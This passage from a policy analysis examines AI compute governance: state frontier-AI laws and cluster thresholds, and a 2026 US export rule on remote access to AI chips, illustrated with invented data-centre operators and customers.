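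The bill's history in the Legislature also suggests this. The August amendments dropped the public price list and cut the fines for operators, so someone had apparently argued the cloud companies' case successfully. But the screening requirement stayed, and both houses passed it at the height of the industry's campaign. If operators had cared strongly about it, that would have been the time to have it removed.

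The two privacy groups on the committee's list, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, supported the bill on condition that legislators amended it. The analysis doesn't give their conditions, so it doesn't show whether they shared CDT's surveillance objection to the federal cloud proposal.

Supporters of open-source models also objected to the shutdown duty because they feared that developers would have to build an off switch into every model they released. The committee responded by clarifying that the switch could be in the hardware used to train or run a model. This made cluster operators' ability to stop a customer's job more important to the bill. SB 53 later dropped the shutdown duties for both developers and operators.

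### Regulating the developer

The third explanation concerns whom the law should regulate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment published in June 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier AI rules should be triggered by a characteristic of the developer, such as its total spending on AI research and development. A threshold on each model's training compute can become outdated as methods change. The risks also depend on how a company handles security, internal use and testing across all its models, which a company-wide rule can cover directly.

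The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are consistent with this view, though it is uncertain whether the essay influenced them. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published the same month, had a documented influence on SB 53, whose findings name it. It was written by a group of academics whom Newsom had asked for advice after the veto, and it recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in SB 53. On thresholds, the group's advice differed from Ball and Ramakrishnan's. The group considered training compute the most attractive cost-based measure, preferably combined with others, and doubted general thresholds based on a developer's size. SB 53 combines training compute with developer size.

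The case for regulating developers is strong where the duty is to make a model safe. Marlow can test its model, fix it or decide not to release it, whereas Lakeshore can only switch off the machines. Treating the cluster as a separate category also caused a drafting problem in SB 1047. An early definition of "developer" excluded "a computing cluster", and the committee asked whether OpenAI would stop being a developer if it bought a cluster and used it only to train its next model. The committee's amendments removed the exclusion.

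But the argument is mainly about whether to regulate companies or their individual models, so it doesn't rule out collecting information about hardware. A register of clusters would fit well beside a rule for companies. Capacity could also help define which companies to regulate, because revenue is a poor sign of what a company can train. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars from investors before it had a product to sell. A company like that could rent or buy a cluster far above 10^20 OP/s, train a model with 10^27 operations, and still have too little revenue to count as a large frontier developer in California. Regulators could identify it by the total computing power it controls.

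The European Union's omission has a simpler legal explanation, though this is also an inference. The AI Act is largely a product-safety law, with duties for companies that put AI systems and models on the European market, and a data centre is not such a product. The Act also never contained a cluster trigger, and European lawmakers adopted it in 2024, before the veto and the revocation.

### A federal task and an outdated number

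State laws may have left out clusters partly because lawmakers saw customer screening as a national security matter for the federal government. The federal proposals were about foreign customers, and a state is poorly placed to judge whether a foreign company is a front for its country's military. Cloud companies also serve customers everywhere from clusters in many states, so fifty different sets of identity checks would be burdensome.

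In his veto message, however, Newsom disagreed with people who said that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and thought that a California-only approach might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal standard that is at least as strict, and officials reviewing the Act's definitions must take federal thresholds into account. The Legislature could have written screening rules with the same kind of exception. When it passed SB 53, the federal cloud proposal of January 2024 was still unfinished, so no federal screening rule was in force for California to duplicate.

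The revocation may also have made a cluster trigger harder for states to justify. SB 1047's drafters had taken their definition of a cluster from the executive order, and a coalition of supporters, including the Future Society, presented the bill as building on the Biden administration's work. By 2025, a state that wanted a cluster trigger would have had to defend the capacity threshold without that federal precedent. But California and New York both kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, which came from the same revoked order.

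The age of the 10^20 figure is a weak explanation for leaving clusters out. Faster chips bring smaller sites over that threshold each year, which might well have made a legislature hesitate to write it into a statute. But a fixed training threshold also becomes outdated, and SB 53 deals with that by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the Act's main definitions every year. The same review could have covered a cluster threshold. No official seems to have cited the figure's age as a reason to drop it.

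A simpler possibility is that information about clusters would have served no purpose under the later laws. It is useful mainly to a government that wants to know about large training runs in advance, and SB 53 doesn't require even developers to announce them. A state that gets involved only when a company releases a model or has an accident has little reason to ask who owns the chips.

### The case for keeping the screening

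MIRI and Chaudhry had asked the federal government to collect more information about cloud customers than it proposed to, and Egan and Heim had set out how to obtain it from billing records. Their arguments apply to the state laws too. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a company that conceals its training run altogether makes no statement. The Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but an unreported training run in which nothing has gone wrong is not an incident, so an engineer at Lakeshore would have nothing to report. The Act's whistleblower protections cover only the developers' own employees.

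Defenders of the later laws can answer that there are few unknown developers to find. Training a model above 10^26 operations still costs a great deal, and most of the companies doing it are famous and advertise the results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line commentary critical of the veto, pointed out that even SB 1047's safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. Regulators can hold well-known companies to such a policy without a cloud company's help. This answer will become less persuasive as the number of developers grows, because a regulator may not recognise every developer behind the dozens of models expected to pass 10^26 operations by the end of 2028.

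A lighter duty than SB 1047's would meet much of the need. A provider could tell the state when one customer rents enough capacity to perform 10^26 operations in, say, 90 days. At one-third utilisation, that takes about 3.9 × 10^19 OP/s, or some 15,400 Blackwell chips at 16 bits. The provider would not have to ask about intentions or inspect anything, and a large company would trigger the duty only a few times a year. The duty would not cover customers who split a run between providers, or companies that own their machines, which would have to report for themselves.

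New York had an agency well suited to enforcing customer-screening duties. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the amended RAISE Act gives broad rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks' anti-money-laundering checks on customers. The department's officials have long experience with know-your-customer (KYC) rules, but the act includes no such rules for frontier AI.

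California's annual review could reopen the subject. In deciding whether to recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model or a frontier developer, the Department of Technology must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Compute providers are the obvious candidates to do this, since their invoices show the most computing power a customer could have used for training. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It can only advise on the definitions, so a duty on compute providers would need a new bill.

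## The 2026 export rule on renting out computing power

In 2026 the US government brought a capacity threshold and customer checks into force as part of export control. BIS published "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect that day, with comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) wrote in its press release that the rule should stop companies from circumventing the limits on chip sales "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

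The main new provision, section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations, requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre that gives restricted-country companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. A company counts as a restricted-country company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

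### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China or to a company from a restricted country located anywhere else. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed this requirement. A Chinese firm therefore could not avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

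BIS treated renting differently. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips in these years, according to a commentary in the National Law Review (2026), which attributes this to data centres that sold computing power to China, and probably also to smuggling.

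BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, capped chip purchases by total processing performance (TPP). A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House put at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. One of the rule's licence exceptions required a certification that also covered renting out the chips. According to a summary on JD Supra, the certification had to reach BIS before the first shipment if the total exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

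Meanwhile, BIS had loosened its policy on direct sales. A rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) moved applications to sell certain chips to China, such as Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they met several conditions. One condition concerned KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, including a list of the remote users. The presumption of denial remained for Chinese companies located elsewhere. An application to supply H200s to a company in Shanghai might therefore be approved, while one to supply its subsidiary in Singapore would probably be refused. The subsidiary could still rent the same chips from another company in Singapore without applying for permission.

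### Twelve million TPP

Section 744.24 applies when a data centre provides restricted-country companies with access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. The formula for one chip is:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × length of the numbers in bits

TPP includes a factor of two because BIS counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. On 16-bit numbers the chip is half as fast, but the numbers are twice as long, so its TPP is the same. The argument over precision that affected the 10^20 OP/s threshold therefore doesn't arise with TPP for this chip.

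Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 758 H100s. BIS did not convert the threshold into numbers of chips, so the first three rows of the table use the National Law Review commentary's estimates. The last row comes from applying the formula to the 8-bit training speed that Nvidia published for its Rubin chips.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
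| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

The B300 row shows that precision can still matter. Nvidia's Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips have the same speed at 8 bits, so the commentary's higher TPP for the B300 must come from its faster 4-bit arithmetic. Rubin has a TPP of 140,000 at 8 bits but only 64,000 at 16 bits, and at 16 bits it would take 188 chips to reach the threshold. If the highest value counts, as the commentary's B300 figure implies, it will take very few newer chips to reach the threshold, and two cabinets of 72 Rubin chips would exceed it.

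Comparing the threshold with that of Executive Order 14110 requires converting it to operations per second. At 8 bits, 12 million TPP is 12,000,000 × 10^12 / 8 = 1.5 × 10^18 OP/s, about one sixty-seventh of the order's 10^20. That much capacity would take about 77 days at full speed to perform 10^25 operations, the training compute at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. At one-third utilisation, it would take about 230 days, and 10^26 operations would take more than six years. Under the threshold, a Chinese company could therefore rent enough capacity to train a substantial model, but not a frontier model in a useful time.

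The threshold measures the capacity that a data centre supplies to restricted-country companies, regardless of the cluster's total size. An operator with 110,000 H100s stays under the threshold if it rents only 700 of them to such companies, while an operator with 1,000 H100s exceeds it by renting 800 to them. The executive order's reporting duty covered only the first operator, whose cluster is above the order's own threshold when measured at 16-bit precision.

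The threshold is also a rate, and none of the published summaries mentions a minimum rental period. A customer who rents 757 H100s for three years, at one-third utilisation, can perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits without putting its provider over the threshold. Renting 10,000 for a day puts the provider over, though at the same utilisation the customer can perform only about 3 × 10^23 operations. The Diffusion Rule's allowance accumulated over a year, but it counted chips shipped rather than how much they were used.

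### One data centre and one customer

Minato Compute, an invented Japanese company, rents out 4,000 H100s near Osaka. That is about 4 × 10^18 OP/s at 16 bits, a twenty-fifth of the executive order's threshold. Its customer Heron Labs, also invented, is a Singaporean company whose parent is headquartered in Shenzhen, which makes Heron a restricted-country company. Heron has rented 700 chips, totalling 11.1 million TPP, since June 2026. Minato is under the threshold and needs no licence.

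In December Heron asks for 300 more chips, which would bring its total to 15.8 million TPP. Although the chips are already in Osaka and would stay there, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", a term that export law normally applies when goods change hands within a foreign country. Minato therefore needs a US government licence before it can give Heron access. WilmerHale explains that this requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the hardware. American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt either. BIS will review applications case by case, and its usual licence exceptions do not apply.

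If Heron had already been renting 1,000 chips before 19 November, a transition provision would apply. A data centre that was already supplying restricted-country companies with a "significant volume of compute power" has 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calculates the deadline as 17 February 2027 and notes that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied. Minato could apply in the first week and still miss the deadline if BIS were slow. The rule does not define "significant volume", although 12 million TPP is the obvious reading. An operator that carries on without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which would make it harder for Minato to buy its next generation of chips.

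Minato cannot avoid the threshold by dividing Heron's chips between two of its own sites. The rule adds up access across "linked data centers", facilities connected to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If Minato ran 400 of Heron's chips in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo as a single pool, Heron would have 12.7 million TPP. Unlike the executive order, SB 1047 and the 2024 BIS proposal, the export rule sets no minimum network speed. It also expressly includes digital links, not only physical ones, so it better covers training methods that need little bandwidth. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve restricted-country customers from the rest.

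Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers it unresolved whether an operator must add up the access of separate restricted-country customers. Suppose Minato rents 400 chips to Heron and 400 to an unrelated company from Beijing. Each customer has access to 6.3 million TPP, and together they have access to 12.7 million. The rule refers to access by "companies" in the plural, which suggests adding them together. Counting each customer separately would also let Minato rent 757 chips to each of five Chinese companies, nearly its whole site, without a licence. The safer assumption is that BIS will add them up.

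The rule is weaker when the customer splits its order among operators. Heron could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators in ten countries. Each operator would supply 11.9 million TPP and have no duties under the rule. Heron would have 7,500 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 78 days at full speed at 8 bits. Training one model over slow connections between ten sites would be somewhat less efficient, and BIS might argue that Heron's own software had linked the data centres. But each operator needs a licence only if it knows of the restricted use, and it would have no easy way to learn about the other nine.

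Heron could also rent from Lakeshore Compute, the invented company in Ohio with 60,000 Blackwell chips. Section 744.24 would not apply, because Lakeshore's chips have never left the United States. According to the National Law Review commentary, the rule, by its terms, does not cover computing power rented from an American site. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers would have covered this case, but the department appears never to have finished it. The government has other ways to deal with a company in Ohio, including subpoenas. Even so, the rule requires American permission for Minato to rent Heron 1,000 older chips in Osaka, but not for Lakeshore to rent it 20,000 newer ones.

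### What a chip supplier has to know

The licence requirement also applies to the companies that sell Minato its hardware. Suppose Minato orders 1,000 more H100s from a server maker while Heron is renting 1,000 of the existing ones. The server maker needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than the permitted amount of computing power. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking about the rentals.

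Under an explanatory note to the section, the seller must obtain information about Minato's KYC checks and be able to pass it on to BIS. The checks must cover whether any of Minato's customers are under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or an embargoed country. If Minato can't or won't provide enough information, the seller has a warning sign and must resolve the doubt before shipping. An official who accuses an exporter normally has to show what the exporter knew, but here the seller is presumed to have knowledge until it finds a satisfactory answer.

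Unlike SB 1047, the note covers ownership, as Egan and Heim had recommended. It is also broader than the export rule's own licence requirement. A customer counts as a restricted-country company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country, but the seller's checks must also reveal other forms of control. If a Chinese fund held 30% of a Singaporean customer with an American parent, the customer would not obviously be a restricted-country company, but the seller would still have to find out about the fund. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the note may widen the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

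The checks must go further, because the threshold covers computing power supplied "to or for" restricted-country companies. Holland & Knight quote the preamble, in which BIS extends this to an unrestricted-country customer that trains AI models (the rule calls AI "Super Intelligence") for a restricted-country company, takes part in such training, or provides models to one. If Heron had no Chinese owners but used 800 of Minato's chips to train a model for a phone maker in Shenzhen, Minato would be over the threshold.

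The rule is much harder to apply to the third situation, providing models. A Singaporean company might use 800 of Minato's chips to run a chatbot for 2,000 businesses, three of them Chinese. It is unclear whether all 800 chips would count, or only the small fraction used to serve the three Chinese customers. Counting all of them would make ordinary software companies risky customers for cloud providers, while counting only the fraction would require measurements that few providers take. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect that data centres may have to amend their contracts with customers, and the customers their own terms of service, to obtain the information.

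According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), even sellers that need no licence must notify the buyer that it will need a BIS licence if it later uses the chips to supply restricted-country companies above the threshold. After that notice, Minato could not plausibly claim ignorance when Heron asked for more chips. BIS can also tell particular companies directly that they need a licence for certain shipments.

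Sellers can rarely avoid the rule by selling a foreign-made server that contains American chips. Export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content, but sellers who know of a restricted use cannot rely on that exemption here.

This arrangement gives the United States leverage over data centres that it could not easily inspect. A Japanese operator might ignore a questionnaire from Washington, but it will probably answer its chip supplier if it wants another delivery. The drawback is that Minato must disclose facts about its customers' owners to a company that also sells to its competitors. BIS learns little from operators that stay below the threshold, because they and their suppliers have to send it the results of the checks only if asked.

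### Recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply when a data centre provides computing power to restricted-country companies only for a "commercial recommender system". According to WilmerHale, the definition covers only systems designed and used solely to sort and recommend things to users, and excludes anything that generates new content. The arrangement must also be reported to BIS. A Chinese online retailer could therefore rent 2,000 of Minato's chips to decide which shoes to show its customers.

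The exemption removes a false positive that Executive Order 14110 had left in place. But it depends on what the customer does with the chips, which a provider usually cannot see. If the retailer also ran a chatbot on the machines at night, the system would no longer be exclusively a recommender and Minato would need a licence. Minato's billing records would look the same either way. Minato could write the limit into the contract and watch for signs such as unusual traffic between servers, but it would still rely mainly on the retailer's word.

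### Whether the ban already applied

For some companies, the rule's preamble may matter more than the new section, because it makes a claim about how an existing control has always applied. The 2023 control, in section 744.23(a)(3), requires a licence to export chips "for an entity" that is a restricted-country company. Many companies had assumed that the entity was the buyer or recipient of the chips. BIS now maintains that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to buyers and recipients. In its view, the control also covers a restricted-country company that bought the chips indirectly, or that was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its total computing power. BIS advised companies in violation to report themselves.

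This test measures a customer's share of a data centre, while the new section measures the amount supplied, so the two can give different results. The table applies both tests to data centres that rent H100s to Heron.

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to Heron | Heron's share | TPP supplied | Over 12 million TPP | Over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 700 | 17.5% | 11.1 million | No | No |
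| 4,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 15.8 million | Yes | No |
| 4,000 | 2,400 | 60% | 38.0 million | Yes | Yes |
| 300 | 200 | 67% | 3.2 million | No | Yes |

The small site in the last row rents most of its machines to one Chinese firm. It is well under the new threshold, but BIS's reading suggests that its supplier needed a licence all along.

Nvidia may have had the same test in mind. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reported that earlier in November the company had told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. Minato could have followed this advice and still rented 1,960 H100s to Chinese companies. Those chips total 31 million TPP, more than two and a half times the new threshold.

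Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", with good reason. BIS had published opinions that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), BIS's May 2026 guidance also did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using their chips, until further notice, if their activities were consistent with the regulations. An operator who had read all this would have had little reason to conclude that renting most of a site to a Chinese company was illegal.

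BIS does have an argument, because the 2009 and 2014 opinions concerned the service of providing computing power, whereas the 2023 control concerns the shipment of chips. If an exporter sends 300 chips to a new site because a Chinese company has already contracted to use 200 of them, it is, in a fairly natural sense, exporting them for that company. The argument is weak if the Chinese customer arrived a year after the chips did, because nobody shipped the chips for that customer and BIS would have to rely on the idea that a change of use is itself a transfer.

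### Authority to regulate a service

The same distinction affects whether BIS had the power to issue section 744.24. WilmerHale quotes BIS's earlier reasoning that a cloud company "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and critics can argue that renting out computing power is none of these.

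BIS seems to have wanted a clearer law. It supported the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) says the Act would let the agency regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. An early draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access and Security Act* (2025), inserts the words "remote access" after "in-country transfers" throughout the statute. The House passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it has not become law. It will lapse if the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

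Congress's failure to pass the bill is some evidence that BIS lacks the authority, but it isn't decisive. To avoid lawsuits, an agency may ask for explicit authority even if it believes it already has enough. The House vote suggests that many legislators would welcome the result, but a court has to apply the statute as it stands.

BIS's authority is strongest over new shipments, one of the three things that section 744.24 regulates. The agency has long refused licences because of what a buyer would do with a product. A rule against shipping chips to a data centre that will serve Chinese customers is an ordinary example of this, even though the buyer's business is a service.

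The rule less clearly covers changes in the use of chips that are already installed. When Minato rents Heron 300 more chips in Osaka, no hardware changes hands, and calling a new line in a rental contract a "transfer" stretches the word's meaning.

The requirement to obtain a licence within 90 days for existing customers has an even weaker legal basis. Minato has not shipped anything or changed what it does, and WilmerHale note that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. This may not matter in practice, because BIS can enforce the requirement by refusing licences for later shipments, and few operators would want to risk their supply of chips to win a lawsuit.

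### Reactions in Washington and abroad

The BIS press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale take the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If so, BIS may be reluctant to enforce the rule, even though it will have to interpret the vaguest terms.

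Industry's first public responses came mostly through law firms, which criticised the short deadline, the undefined terms and the claim about past conduct. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the rule the most significant expansion of controls on advanced computing so far under the Trump administration. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies use the comment period to challenge the threshold and the way operators must add up TPP.

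A second part of the rule may be more disruptive for governments in Southeast Asia. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers smuggling more likely through these countries than through others. If Minato were in Malaysia, its supplier would need a licence for every covered shipment.

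Recipients with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS each month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must include the parties and their parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Chaudhry wanted similar sales reports from chip makers in 2024, but BIS will have no reports from cluster owners to compare these with.

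Malaysia plans to collect some of the information that an owner could provide. The week before the rule appeared, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The article gives no threshold, start date or penalty for this requirement. The announcement was not a response to the published rule, but Malaysia has an incentive to follow through because the Commerce Department will reportedly watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions.

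Of the measures adopted or announced by late 2026, Malaysia's plan most resembles the duty on owners in Executive Order 14110. If it required companies to list their chips by type, it would also give officials the kind of inventory that MIRI had requested from BIS, and they could check that inventory against electricity figures. For example, 10,000 H100s alone would draw up to 7 megawatts when busy. If a company declared that many imported H100s but its site used only 1 megawatt month after month, either the chips were idle or the company had sent them elsewhere, which is the smuggling that BIS is worried about.

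Import and electricity records would not show who was renting the chips. Even with perfect records of both, a Malaysian official could not tell whether a data centre was supplying Chinese companies with 5 million TPP or 50 million. That information is in the operator's contracts and customer files, and under the American rule the company selling the chips will usually be the first outsider to ask for it.
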